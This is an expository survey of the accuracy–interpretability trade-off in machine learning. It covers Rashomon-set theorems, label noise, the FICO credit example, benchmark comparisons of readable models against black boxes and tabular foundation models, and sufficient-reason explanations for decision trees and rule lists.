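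A theorem by Semenova and colleagues gives one reason why a large set of good models should contain a simple one. It treats the simple models as a random draw from the complex class. If 1 percent of 100,000 models are nearly as good as the best on new cases, a draw of 526 gives a 99 percent chance that the best simple model on the training data will have an error close to the lowest possible in the whole class. If only 0.1 percent are that good, it takes a draw of 5,156. The researchers admit that this assumption is artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

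Their more realistic theorem drops the lottery and assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it. For classifiers, the distance can be the share of cases on which two models disagree. Suppose every good forest has a short tree that disagrees with it on at most 1 percent of cases, and θ is 2 points. The best forest is wrong on 27 percent of cases, so its nearby tree is wrong on at most 28 percent, within the limit of 29.

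A second forest might be wrong on 28 percent of cases and disagree with the best forest on more than 2 percent. It also has a short tree that disagrees with it on at most 1 percent of cases, so that tree is wrong on at most 29 percent. This can't be the same tree as before, because two forests within 1 percent of the same tree can disagree with each other on at most 2 percent. Each further good forest that disagrees with all the earlier ones on more than 2 percent of cases adds another short tree.

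The theorem applies to any loss that changes by at most K × δ when the model moves by a distance δ. For such a loss, the Rashomon set contains at least as many simple models as the number of good models that can fit in it more than 2δ apart. A larger set has room for more good models at that spacing.

If a short tree lies within 1 percent of the best forest, it is nearly as accurate, however many other good models there are. The size of the Rashomon set mainly affects how many good short trees exist. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check in practice, but they offer an indirect clue: if several very different methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

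They also tracked the ratio on 52 public datasets while allowing deeper trees or more flexible curves. Each time, the best model's training error fell at first and then levelled off, after which extra complexity only made good models a smaller share of the class. This shows that extra complexity eventually stops helping within a family of models, but not that the tree at that point would match a neural network.

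### Why noise favours simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why Rashomon sets are often large. They use "noise" to mean randomness in the class labels. For example, whether a released prisoner commits another crime within two years depends partly on things no record contains, such as whether the person finds a job.

Suppose chance flips each class label with probability r. A model with a true error of e then appears to be wrong in two situations. Either it is wrong and the label has stayed put, which happens in a share e(1 − r) of cases, or it is right and the label has flipped, which happens in a share (1 − e)r. Adding these gives

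observed error = r + (1 − 2r) × e

| Flip rate r | Complex model, true error 2% | Simple model, true error 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 10% | 8 |
| 0.1 | 11.6% | 18% | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 30.8% | 34% | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the complex model is the best available and θ is 4 points, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set when the labels are clean and inside it when r is 0.3. Noise also makes the gap harder to detect. On 500 test cases with clean labels, the complex model's measured error typically varies by about 0.6 points by chance. At r = 0.3 it varies by about 2.1 points, not much less than the gap.

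The paper describes a path from noise to simple models:

1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next.
2. Error on the training cases therefore becomes a worse guide to error on new ones.
3. The analyst notices the overfitting on held-out cases and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models come close to the best one, so even simpler models may also do well.

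Semenova and colleagues flipped labels in four real datasets and found that testing on held-out cases favoured shallower CART trees as the noise increased. In a further experiment on 12 datasets, they flipped up to a quarter of the labels and found that the total number of good trees of a limited depth rose on average. They note that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on such experiments, without tight theoretical bounds.

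The argument treats clerical errors and real chance alike, but they have different consequences. If clerks mistyped 30 percent of the outcomes, the simple model in the table still gets five times as many people wrong as the complex one, and the bad records hide the difference. If real chance flipped those outcomes instead, nobody could have predicted which ones, and the simple model really does make only 3.2 more mistakes per hundred cases. The paper cites reports of 8 to 38.5 percent label noise in real datasets, but the works behind that range are about deep learning, and at least three of them deal with images, where wrong labels are mostly annotation mistakes.

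The path also depends on a shortage of data, because the analyst in step 3 switches to a simpler class when the sample is too small to support a complex one. The 3.2-point gap doesn't shrink as the sample grows, and with 50,000 test cases chance changes the measured error by only about 0.2 points. A lender with millions of records may be able to learn the complex model despite the noise, and would then see its advantage clearly.

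### The FICO credit data

The favourite example in this literature comes from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. For a competition in 2018 it released records with 23 inputs on people's credit histories, and asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then to explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compare these models on the data:

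| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% ± 1.7 |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% ± 2.2 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% ± 2.4 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary between the classes) | 72.7% ± 2.3 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% ± 2.3 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% ± 2.0 |
| Sparse additive model, 11 inputs | 72.4% ± 1.2 |
| Single tree, 7 leaves | about 72% |

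The results vary by about 2 points between test sets, so the order of the models means little. GOSDT found the tree in 8.1 seconds, and the sparse additive model took about 3 seconds. The sparse additive model has no terms for pairs of inputs, whereas a tree works entirely by combining inputs. Rudin's own group had entered the two-layer additive model in a contest whose organisers hadn't expected a readable model to be possible, and it won a prize.

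The models also rely on different information. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 percent but the two-layer additive model's by only 1 percent. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised logistic regression's loss by 23 percent and left the additive model's unchanged. This is an example of Breiman's Rashomon effect in real data, and it means a reader can't learn from any one of these models which inputs matter for default in general.

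On this evidence, nobody needs a black box for the FICO data. But the methods may all score about 72 percent because chance decides the remaining cases, or because they all missed the same pattern, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Logistic regression did as well as any other method, so FICO is an easy case for the argument that a simple model can match a complex one, and it is little evidence of how common such cases are.

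### Rudin's answer to Breiman

Breiman used the Rashomon effect to criticise statisticians who fitted one model and trusted it as a description of nature. In her 2025 reply to him, Rudin argues that the effect also undermines his Occam dilemma, because a large collection of good models is likely to include some readable ones.

Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimised trees. Such models can differ greatly from a linear model. For example, the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, a curve that an additive model can follow but a linear one can't. Optimised trees can also do better than those CART produces. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely found a tree good enough for the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsamples.

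Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), raised a similar objection in his comment on Breiman's 2001 paper. He reported that all his models with 27 to 36 inputs had performed equally well on test cases. His additive scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method seemed to be an exception, but Rudin thinks such results are the norm for noisy problems.

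That restriction is the main refinement in her reply. In a noisy problem, two people with identical records can have different outcomes, as with loans, crime and much of medicine. In a non-noisy problem, the input determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She counts computer vision and language as non-noisy and accepts that huge neural networks dominate both. She writes that such networks have had no impact on many noisy problems "because they can't".

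The theorems don't support that last phrase. They give conditions under which a simple model does nearly as well as a complex one, but they don't cover problems where those conditions fail. Noise alone isn't enough either, since Rudin adds that simple functions must also represent the complex ones well. Language models, for example, train by predicting the next word of a text, which is often very uncertain, yet large networks do this far better than any model a person could read. Clean labels don't always require a complex model, either. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little noise, on which almost any method does well because the classes are far apart. Tabular foundation models, which are large networks trained in advance on many tables, are now a harder test of her claim about noisy tables.

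### Patterns that no small tree can match

Sometimes no smaller tree comes close to the true pattern. Take ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and let the class label be "odd" if an odd number of them are on and "even" otherwise. Mathematicians call this function parity. Flipping any one switch changes the label, so a tree must test all ten on every path, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. Any tree that stops after nine tests is wrong in half of all cases, because the untested switch is on in half of the cases at each leaf. No useful value of δ therefore exists for trees of that depth. The example of borrowers whose instalments had to match their income was a parity problem with two switches, so four leaves were enough.

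Noisy outcomes don't always make the trade-off between accuracy and readability disappear. If chance flips 30 percent of the labels, the full tree has an observed error of 30 percent, while the formula gives 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50 percent, for the tree with nine questions. Even with this much noise, the smaller tree's error is 20 points higher.

Parity is hard for trees that test one switch at a time, but people can easily count the switches that are on and check whether the total is odd. If someone adds the result of that check to the data as an input, a tree needs only one test. Rudin's claim therefore depends heavily on her condition that the inputs be meaningful, which assumes that somebody has already found the quantities in which the pattern is simple.

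Rudin and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that simpler trees can closely approximate more complex tree models, partly because one deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees exactly. But that deeper tree may be far too large to read, and a shallow tree may approximate it poorly, as the parity function shows. Their claim that trees kept shallow enough to avoid overfitting are easier to approximate is better supported. They also concede that Rashomon sets can be tiny when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. The same is true when imitating a black box already in use, since its inputs determine its outputs. For that task, they expect a trade-off between simplicity and fit.

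Bressan (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, gives a more general account of when closeness holds. Fix a stock of simple yes-or-no questions and a pattern to be learned. Exactly one of three things is then true:

- Trees built from those questions can't approximate the pattern to every desired accuracy. For example, questions about home-ownership alone can't recover a pattern that depends on income.
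- They can, but no general formula limits how deep the tree must be for a given accuracy.
- Some fixed depth is enough for every level of accuracy and every distribution of cases.

Under the last possibility, the fixed depth may still be too large for the model to be readable. Parity on ten switches is an example, with a depth of ten.

### Good rules that are hard to find

Even when a simple model exists, a program may not be able to find it in reasonable time. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule set with three alternatives, such as "default if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient program can always learn such a rule set from data if it must give its answer in that form.

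The task becomes feasible if the program may give its answer in a longer form. The rule set above is equivalent to eight triples that must all hold, starting with "(A or C or E) and (A or C or F)". If each alternative had five conditions, there would be 125 triples. A program can treat each possible triple as a new input and learn which ones to join, and for 20 original inputs there are 64,000 triples to consider. The result gives the same answers as the short rules, but few people could read it. So a trade-off between accuracy and readability can appear in practice even when a perfectly accurate, readable model exists.

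This result is about the worst case. The seven-leaf FICO tree took seconds to compute. Rudin accepts that readable models "may be hard to find through optimization" but argues that in high-stakes decisions the extra computing costs less than a flawed model.

Images pose a different problem, because a rule about single pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin points to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow, and are nearly as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can follow the comparisons and how they add up to a class label. But a deep network still computes which parts count as similar, so such a model isn't readable in the way a short rule list is.

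Nobody can know in advance whether a readable model will come close to a black box's accuracy, so Rudin and colleagues advise analysts to fit black boxes first and then try to match them with modern readable methods. If CART falls short, a better tree may still exist, but an exact method can give stronger evidence that none does. Suppose a lender's black box is wrong on 20 percent of new cases, and the exact method proves that every tree with up to ten leaves is wrong on at least 25 percent of a large training set. Then almost certainly no tree of that size, using those inputs, can match the black box, and the lender must find better inputs, use a larger model or accept the extra mistakes.

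## What comparisons on real data show

With an exact search, one lender can measure how much less accurate its best small tree is than a black box. To learn how often readable models are less accurate, and by how much, researchers run many methods on many datasets. The gaps they find range from almost zero to nearly nine percentage points, largely because they define "readable" differently.

### An early count

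Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022), in *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, compared readable models with black boxes on 90 classification datasets. The black boxes were more accurate on 69 percent of them. Most of the gaps in accuracy were small, but a few were very large. The complexity of the model that the data required and the amount of noise in the data helped explain the size of a gap.

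Two equally good methods rarely tie exactly, so each would come out ahead on about half of the datasets by luck. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the 69 percent figure.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a popular account by members of the team, describes a white box as a few simple rules or a linear model with few parameters. It puts the limit of human comprehension at about seven rules or nodes, a strict standard. The article reports that a readable model lost no accuracy on almost 70 percent of the datasets, nearly the reverse of the paper's result. Perhaps the article counts very small losses as no loss, but the similarity between the two figures suggests that somebody reversed the finding.

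### Additive models, and readable models against each other

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, asked the same question about additive models. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. Tuning them all took 68,500 training runs, about 245 for each method on each dataset. They also inspected the additive models' graphs to judge how easy they are to read.

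They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and readability on tabular data. The word "strict", like "necessarily" in Rudin's version of the claim, allows for exceptions, so a lender could still lose accuracy on its own data by choosing a readable model. The finding is also about models made of curves, so it can't be applied to short rule lists.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, but did not include any black boxes. They used 137 datasets for predicting numbers and 79 for classification, all from a public collection of 450. They count 16 readable methods, nine for numbers and seven for classification, but four appear in both groups, so only 12 are distinct. These include explainable boosting machines (EBMs), GOSDT, ordinary decision trees and logistic regression.

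Their broad definition of readable covers any method that is simulatable, decomposable or algorithmically transparent, the three properties that Lipton distinguished. It therefore includes k-nearest neighbours, which gives a new case the most common class among the training cases most similar to it. Such a model has no rules or curves to read, although anyone can understand the procedure.

EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, generally did best at predicting numbers. Measurable properties of a dataset, such as how close its pattern is to a straight line, helped predict which method would do best. In classification, the methods had no stable ranking, and the same kinds of properties didn't help predict the best one. Methods that explicitly search for small models took much longer to train, which the researchers call an "interpretability tax".

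Because there is no overall ranking of readable classifiers, a study that compares a black box with only one of them will overstate the accuracy gap wherever another would have suited the data better. A lender should try several and choose between them using cases kept out of the final test.

Billa and colleagues also simplified their data. They used only classification problems with two classes, dropped the columns with the most missing values, and then deleted every row that was still incomplete. Hospital records are rarely this complete, and how a method handles missing values could change its ranking.

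### Rule learners on 30 datasets

The least favourable recent results for readable models come from *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026), which tested rule learners on 30 public datasets with up to 64 inputs and 19,000 cases. The paper's own method, FERL, grows a tree with *fuzzy* conditions, which can hold to any degree between 0 and 1.

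Suppose the threshold for "low income" is $40,000, with a band of $2,000 on either side. An income of $38,000 or less is fully low, one of $42,000 or more is not low at all, and one of $41,000 is low to degree 0.25. In its larger versions, FERL finds the best threshold on each of many resampled copies of the data and uses the median. It makes the band wider the more the thresholds differ between copies.

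FERL treats a rule that holds only partly as partial evidence. Say one rule holds to degree 0.8 and 75 percent of the training cases it covers repaid. FERL gives 0.6 to "repay" and 0.2 to "default", and treats the remaining 0.2 as ignorance. It rejects "default", which trails by 0.4, because adding all of the ignorance to it would not close the gap. If the rule held only to degree 0.5, FERL would give 0.375 to "repay" and 0.125 to "default", leaving 0.5 as ignorance. It would then keep both labels, which amounts to abstaining.

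To measure accuracy, the researchers made every method choose a single label. They trained on 60 percent of each dataset and kept the rest for testing and calibration.

| Average over 30 datasets | Accuracy | Rules or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| SamRuLe (rule lists learned from samples) | 70.5% | 15 |
| FERL, compact | 77.8% | 6 |
| C4.5 | 78.2% | 254 |
| Fuzzy-UCS (evolved fuzzy rules) | 78.6% | 1,483 |
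| FERL, medium | 79.2% | 43 |
| NeuRules (rules trained like a neural network) | 79.3% | 19 |
| CART | 79.8% | 175 |
| FIGS (a sum of small trees) | 80.6% | 28 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1% | – |
| FERL, deep | 83.2% | 143 |
| Gradient boosting (boosted trees) | 85.6% | – |
| Random forest | 86.6% | – |

The six-rule model was nearly nine points less accurate than the random forest. The 143-rule model was 3.4 points less accurate than the forest. It was significantly more accurate than every other rule learner, but not significantly more accurate than logistic regression. The number of rules alone doesn't explain FERL's improvement, because the deep version also combines its rules differently. More rules don't always make a model more accurate, either. Fuzzy-UCS used more than 50 times as many rules as FIGS and was two points less accurate.

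A reader could memorize the compact model, because it has at most 15 rules on any dataset and its conditions use preset words such as "low", "medium" and "high". The deep model's 143 rules are too many to remember. Only a handful apply to any one case, but the reader has to combine their degrees and class shares to get the answer.

Abstaining might have closed the gap, since a model whose confidence is reliable can pass uncertain cases to a person. The researchers let each model answer its most confident cases first and averaged its error rate over every possible stopping point. The deep version of FERL scored 9.2 percent, compared with 19.9 for CART and 10.6 for logistic regression. The random forest scored 6.3, so its confidence was also a better guide to which of its answers were correct.

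A further experiment shows how much a linear model's accuracy can depend on its size. A neural network estimated named attributes of birds in photographs, and a readable model then used these attributes to choose among 200 species. Logistic regression identified 70.7 percent of the birds and FERL 65.2 percent. When the researchers allowed logistic regression only as many attributes as FERL's tree used, its accuracy fell to 58.1 percent. A reader who looked only at the full model's largest weights would have missed much of what made it accurate. On a collection of animal photographs, the same restriction did not reduce its accuracy.

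### Accuracy against size

*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compares accuracy with the number of pieces in a model. It introduces IAIML, a method for problems like that of the 40 borrowers, where neither income type nor instalment type alone predicts repayment. Many rule learners discard such inputs before trying them together.

IAIML scores each pair of inputs by how much the two together reveal about the class label, minus what each reveals alone. For the borrowers, the pair scores one bit, the maximum for a problem with two equally common classes. One version, IAIML-R, lets high-scoring inputs into its search for patterns of at most two conditions. The other, IAIML-A, gives the model the product, sum and differences of high-scoring pairs as new inputs. Both then fit a logistic regression to a limited number of pieces.

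Krishnamoorthy gave every method the same chance to be tuned, split each dataset into five parts, and tested on each part in turn. The settings were chosen using a three-way split of the other four parts, so the test cases never influenced them.

The panel has 40 datasets, but 16 of these are artificial. On the 24 real ones, the averages were:

| Method | AUC | F1 | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
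| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.909 | 0.780 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.908 | 0.768 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.908 | 0.771 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 0.730 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.900 | 0.758 | 140 |
| IAIML-A | 0.898 | 0.755 | 134 |

The EBM matched the boosted trees, and the more compact methods lost about one point of AUC. RuleFit's gap was much larger in F1, at five points. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, while F1 also depends on the cut-off between the classes. RuleFit ranked cases nearly as well as LightGBM, so a better cut-off might recover some of the lost F1.

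The paper's main result is that IAIML needs 14 to 28 times fewer components than the EBM and the boosted trees, but that range includes the artificial datasets. On the real ones it is about 12 to 23 times. A component is one leaf for boosted trees, one rule or weighted input for RuleFit, and one cell of a lookup table for an EBM. This count is unfair to the EBM because people read its cells as points on a curve, so 2,278 cells may amount to a few dozen graphs. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that the units aren't equivalent, and adds that RuleFit's rules are typically longer than IAIML's patterns.

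The study is good evidence that a model can shrink from thousands of components to about 130 with little loss of accuracy. Even the compact models had well over 100 components, though, so it doesn't test lists short enough to fit on an index card.

Across all 40 datasets, IAIML-A trailed the EBM by 1.40 points of AUC and LightGBM by 1.26. Only the gap to the EBM was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, because the EBM won more consistently. But LightGBM beat IAIML-A on 26 datasets and lost on 13, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

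The readable method did best on some small datasets, where simple models have the advantage of overfitting less. The better version of IAIML beat every rival by 0.5 to 1 point on three sets of medical records, with 155, 303 and 768 patients.

### Have tabular foundation models widened the gap?

Fumanal-Idocin and Krishnamoorthy used forests and boosted trees as their main black boxes. As of late 2026, tabular foundation models predict better than either on standard benchmarks. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe one that is trained on invented tables. A program makes each table by drawing a random graph of causes and effects and passing random values through it. Some points in the graph become the inputs and another becomes the outcome. The first stage of training uses 64 tables in each of 500,000 steps, or 32 million tables in all.

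The finished network has about 29 million internal numbers, or weights. A lender would give it the records of past borrowers, including their outcomes, and the records of new applicants. The network predicts the applicants' outcomes by comparing the two sets of records, without any training on the lender's data. It is a complete black box because each prediction depends on both the weights and the whole table of past borrowers.

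Researchers can compare such networks with readable models on TabArena, a public benchmark that keeps adding methods. It has 51 datasets, 38 of them for classification. Cheng and colleagues print its full tables for October 2026, with 99 entries.

The main score, Elo, comes from chess. Each dataset is a match between every pair of methods, and the ratings are set so that

expected share of wins for A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B − A) ÷ 400))

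where A and B are the two ratings. TabArena fixes a random forest with default settings at 1,000. A lead of 382 points means that a method should win on 90 percent of datasets. The lead is the same whether its AUC is higher by 0.001 each time or by 0.1, because Elo counts wins and ignores their size.

"Improvability" does measure size. For one dataset it is

improvability = (method's error − lowest error of any method) ÷ method's error

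and TabArena averages it over the datasets. If a method has an error of 0.10 and the best one has 0.08, the improvability is 20 percent. Lower is better. For problems with two classes, the error is one minus the AUC.

These are the relevant rows from the table for the 38 classification datasets. "Tuned" means that the benchmark tried many settings and averaged several of the resulting models.

| Method | Elo | Improvability |
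|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 4.1% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,845 | 9.2% |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1,464 | 17.7% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,416 | 19.3% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,302 | 22.1% |
| EBM, default settings | 1,245 | 23.6% |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,225 | 23.1% |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1,185 | 23.9% |
| Linear model, tuned | 1,070 | 32.1% |

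The tuned EBM's rating drops to 1,254 and the linear model's to 988 in the overall table, which adds 13 datasets for predicting numbers. The linear model does especially badly at predicting numbers, with a rating of 435, so its overall rating understates how well it classifies.

By the Elo formula, the tuned EBM should lose to LimiX-2 on about 97 percent of classification datasets and to tuned LightGBM on about two thirds. If the best AUC on a dataset were 0.930 and each method had its average improvability, LimiX-2 would have an AUC of 0.927, RealMLP 0.915, LightGBM 0.913, the EBM 0.910 and the linear model 0.897. The EBM would be 0.005 behind RealMLP, the best conventional method, and 0.017 behind LimiX-2, the foundation model.

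Foundation models have widened the gap on TabArena by more than the previous gap between an EBM and a well-tuned neural network. The 627-point Elo lead doesn't show whether a lender would notice a difference of 1.7 points of AUC.

The averaging in the "tuned" rows also affects readability. Averaging the scores of several EBMs still gives a sum of curves, but averaging their probabilities generally doesn't. An EBM with default settings performs only slightly worse, so this makes little difference to the comparison.

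Improvability can make tiny differences look large on easy datasets. If the best AUC on a dataset is 0.999 and the EBM reaches 0.995, the EBM's improvability is 80 percent, although the two models rank almost every pair of cases the same way. On a noisy dataset with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, it is only 4 percent. An average of 22 percent could come from tiny absolute gaps on a few easy datasets or from moderate gaps on many datasets.

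That limits what we can conclude from TabArena about Rudin's claim that simple models do as well as complex ones on noisy problems. TabArena's datasets clearly don't all resemble the FICO credit data, on which all methods scored about the same, because the EBM's improvability would then be close to zero. But the tables don't separate noisy datasets from clean ones, so her claim could still hold for the noisy ones. Cheng and colleagues warn that their model may do worse on real data with a weak signal, because they excluded invented tables with too little signal when training it.

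Foundation models have also had most of their success on datasets where the test cases resemble the training cases. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by the maker of one leading foundation model, uses BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. The benchmark also includes harder tests, such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data or for a later period. Earlier foundation models fell behind tuned conventional methods in such tests. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 narrows the gap, but tuned neural networks still do best on very large tables and when the test cases come from new groups or later periods.

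A lender always predicts for a later period, so these tests are closer to its situation. BeyondArena's tables don't include EBMs, but they do include linear models, which have an improvability of 31 percent in classification, compared with 22 percent for tuned LightGBM and 10 percent for the best foundation model. On average, linear models show no advantage in coping with change, though one might expect a simple model to have one. BeyondArena's Elo ratings use XGBoost as the fixed point, so they can't be compared with TabArena's.

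### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between rules and curves. A person who wants a rule such as "if income is low" gives up more accuracy than one who will accept a graph of risk against income. Krishnamoorthy tested all methods on the same 24 real datasets, and the EBM was within 0.2 points of the best black box, while the compact rule methods were about a point behind. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez included no additive model with curves, but plain logistic regression was more accurate than every rule learner in their table except the deep version of FERL.

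The choice of datasets probably also accounts for part of the nine-point gap, though the published averages don't show how much. Krishnamoorthy and Billa used only problems with two classes, whereas some of the 30 datasets in the FERL study have many. An ordinary tree with six leaves can name at most six classes, so it must get most cases wrong on a problem like recognising the 26 letters of the alphabet.

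Tuning can reverse a result. With default settings, the EBM has a higher Elo rating on TabArena than either LightGBM or XGBoost. Tuning adds 57 points to the EBM's rating but 231 to LightGBM's, which puts LightGBM well ahead. A researcher who ran both with default settings, as Nori and colleagues did in 2019, could honestly report that the readable model was no less accurate. Restricting the black box has a similar effect. Antony and colleagues found almost no difference between about seven rules and a random forest, but they had kept the forest's trees shallow.

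Averages also hide the cases that would matter most to an individual user. One of Krishnamoorthy's artificial datasets has a pattern based on remainders after division, which sums and products can't express. IAIML-A scored an AUC of 0.710 on it, nearly 29 points below IAIML-R's 0.997. IAIML-A's average over all 40 datasets is 0.6 points lower than IAIML-R's, but its average over the other 39 is slightly higher. IAIML-A had the higher AUC on 17 of the 40 datasets and the lower on 14, with nine ties, so the averages don't reliably predict which version will do better on a given dataset.

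Black boxes can fail in the same way. On another artificial dataset, a parity pattern over two groups of three inputs, all six methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

A lender's dataset could be among the majority with a small gap or the few with a very large one. Goethals and colleagues found that noise and complexity help explain the gap, but a lender can't measure either directly before fitting models. So it has to fit both kinds of model to its own records, as Rudin and colleagues advise, preferably training on earlier years and testing on later ones.

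## Whether the rule that fires is the reason for the prediction

Suppose the lender has chosen a readable model, and an applicant asks why it labelled them "default". In a series of papers, the computer scientists Joao Marques-Silva and Alexey Ignatiev and several colleagues have argued that the rule that matched the applicant's case is not a reliable answer, because it may include irrelevant conditions or omit some that affected the prediction.

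### Sufficient reasons

Take a very simple classifier that predicts "repay" for anyone who has a guarantor or savings. Write x1 = 1 if the applicant has a guarantor and x2 = 1 if they have savings, so that the label is "repay" when "x1 or x2" is true. A tree for this might ask about x1 first:

1. Does the applicant have a guarantor? If so, predict "repay".
2. If not, do they have savings? If so, predict "repay". Otherwise, predict "default".

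An applicant with savings but no guarantor has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and both conditions are on their path through the tree. Their savings alone were enough for the label, which would have been the same with a guarantor. But the path, read as a reason, is "you have no guarantor, and you have savings", which includes a condition that made no difference.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give an exact definition of a better answer, which they call an abductive explanation and others call a sufficient reason. Let κ be the classifier and v the applicant's case. A set S of inputs is sufficient if

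for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every input i in S, then κ(x) = κ(v)

Fixing those inputs at the applicant's values guarantees the label, whatever the other inputs are. The set is a sufficient reason if it is also minimal, meaning that removing any input would break the guarantee. Here {x1, x2} is sufficient but not minimal, {x2} is a sufficient reason, and {x1} isn't sufficient because some people without a guarantor get "default".

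A second tree could test savings first and still give everyone the same label as the first tree, but this applicant's path would then contain only x2 = 1. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, study such pairs of trees, which differ in structure but make the same prediction in every possible case. A path depends on the order of the tests, but the sufficient reasons are the same for both trees.

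A prediction can have more than one sufficient reason. An applicant with both a guarantor and savings has two, since either alone would be enough. The number can grow very quickly with the size of the tree. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev construct a family of trees in which one with 7 yes-or-no inputs and 21 nodes has a case with eight sufficient reasons, and one with 41 inputs and 123 nodes has a case with more than a million.

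Finding one of them is easy in a tree, however. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, describe a method that works like this:

1. Start with the inputs on the path, and let all other inputs take any value.
2. Free one input on the path as well, and walk down the tree again, following every branch that the fixed inputs allow.
3. If any of these walks ends at a different label, fix the input again. Otherwise, leave it free.
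4. Repeat for each remaining input on the path.

For the applicant with savings, freeing x1 opens a branch that also ends in "repay", so x1 stays free. Freeing x2 as well would open a branch that ends in "default", so x2 stays fixed. The running time is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the size of the tree. Finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every tree.

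### Trees: unneeded conditions

A tree path always guarantees its label, because every case that meets all its conditions ends at the same leaf. Its only possible fault is that it includes unnecessary conditions, and Izza and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how many. If the label is "yes" when at least one of m inputs is 1, any tree that classifies every case correctly has a path with m conditions, only one of which is needed. With 20 inputs, that path has 19 inputs equal to 0 and then one equal to 1, though the last condition alone guarantees a "yes". Better tree learning can't prevent this, since even the smallest correct tree has such a path.

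A real example is a five-leaf tree that a forerunner of GOSDT learned from the COMPAS criminal-justice records to predict whether someone will reoffend. It predicts "yes" for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, and all three facts are on the path. It would also predict "yes" if the same person had a juvenile record, so age and prior offences are sufficient. Anyone who took the whole path as the reason might think that a clean juvenile record had counted *towards* a prediction of reoffending. Three of the tree's five paths contain an unneeded input.

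*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) distinguishes two ways a condition can be redundant. A condition is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of its own rule. For example, "at least one missed payment" is locally redundant in a rule that already requires two. A condition is globally redundant if dropping it would only add cases that other rules with the same label already cover. The condition x1 = 0 in the savings example is globally redundant, because the applicants it excludes from the second leaf all get "repay" at the first.

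### Rule lists: conditions that aren't in the rule

In a rule list, the matching rule can also contain too little. A rule fires only if every earlier rule has failed, and those failures are part of what produced the label. The three-line loan list predicts "default" for anyone with two or more missed payments, then "repay" for anyone with an income above $40,000, and "default" for everyone else. These are the sufficient reasons for four of the ten applicants, written as ranges instead of exact values:

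| Applicant | Missed payments | Income | Condition in the line that fires | Sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | $52,000 | two or more missed payments | two or more missed payments |
| B | 0 | $61,000 | income above $40,000 | income above $40,000 *and* fewer than two missed payments |
| D | 0 | $28,000 | none | income of $40,000 or less |
| E | 2 | $30,000 | two or more missed payments | two or more missed payments; *or* income of $40,000 or less |

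The line that fires fully explains the prediction only for A. For B, the explanation "we accepted you because you earn more than $40,000" is false as a general rule, since A also earns more than that and was turned down. The line that fires for D has no conditions, but D's low income is enough to determine the label.

E's missed payments are sufficient for the prediction of "default", but so is E's low income, because anyone who earns $40,000 or less gets "default" from either line 1 or line 3. To find this second reason, a reader has to look at the lines below the one that fired.

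It matters if E asks what would have to change. *No silver bullet* calls the answer a contrastive explanation, meaning a minimal set of inputs that could change the label if they took other values. E would need both fewer missed payments and a higher income to get the loan, while B would lose the loan if either input got worse. Every contrastive explanation includes at least one input from every sufficient reason. A lender who tells E only about the missed payments is telling the truth, but E may clear them up and be refused again.

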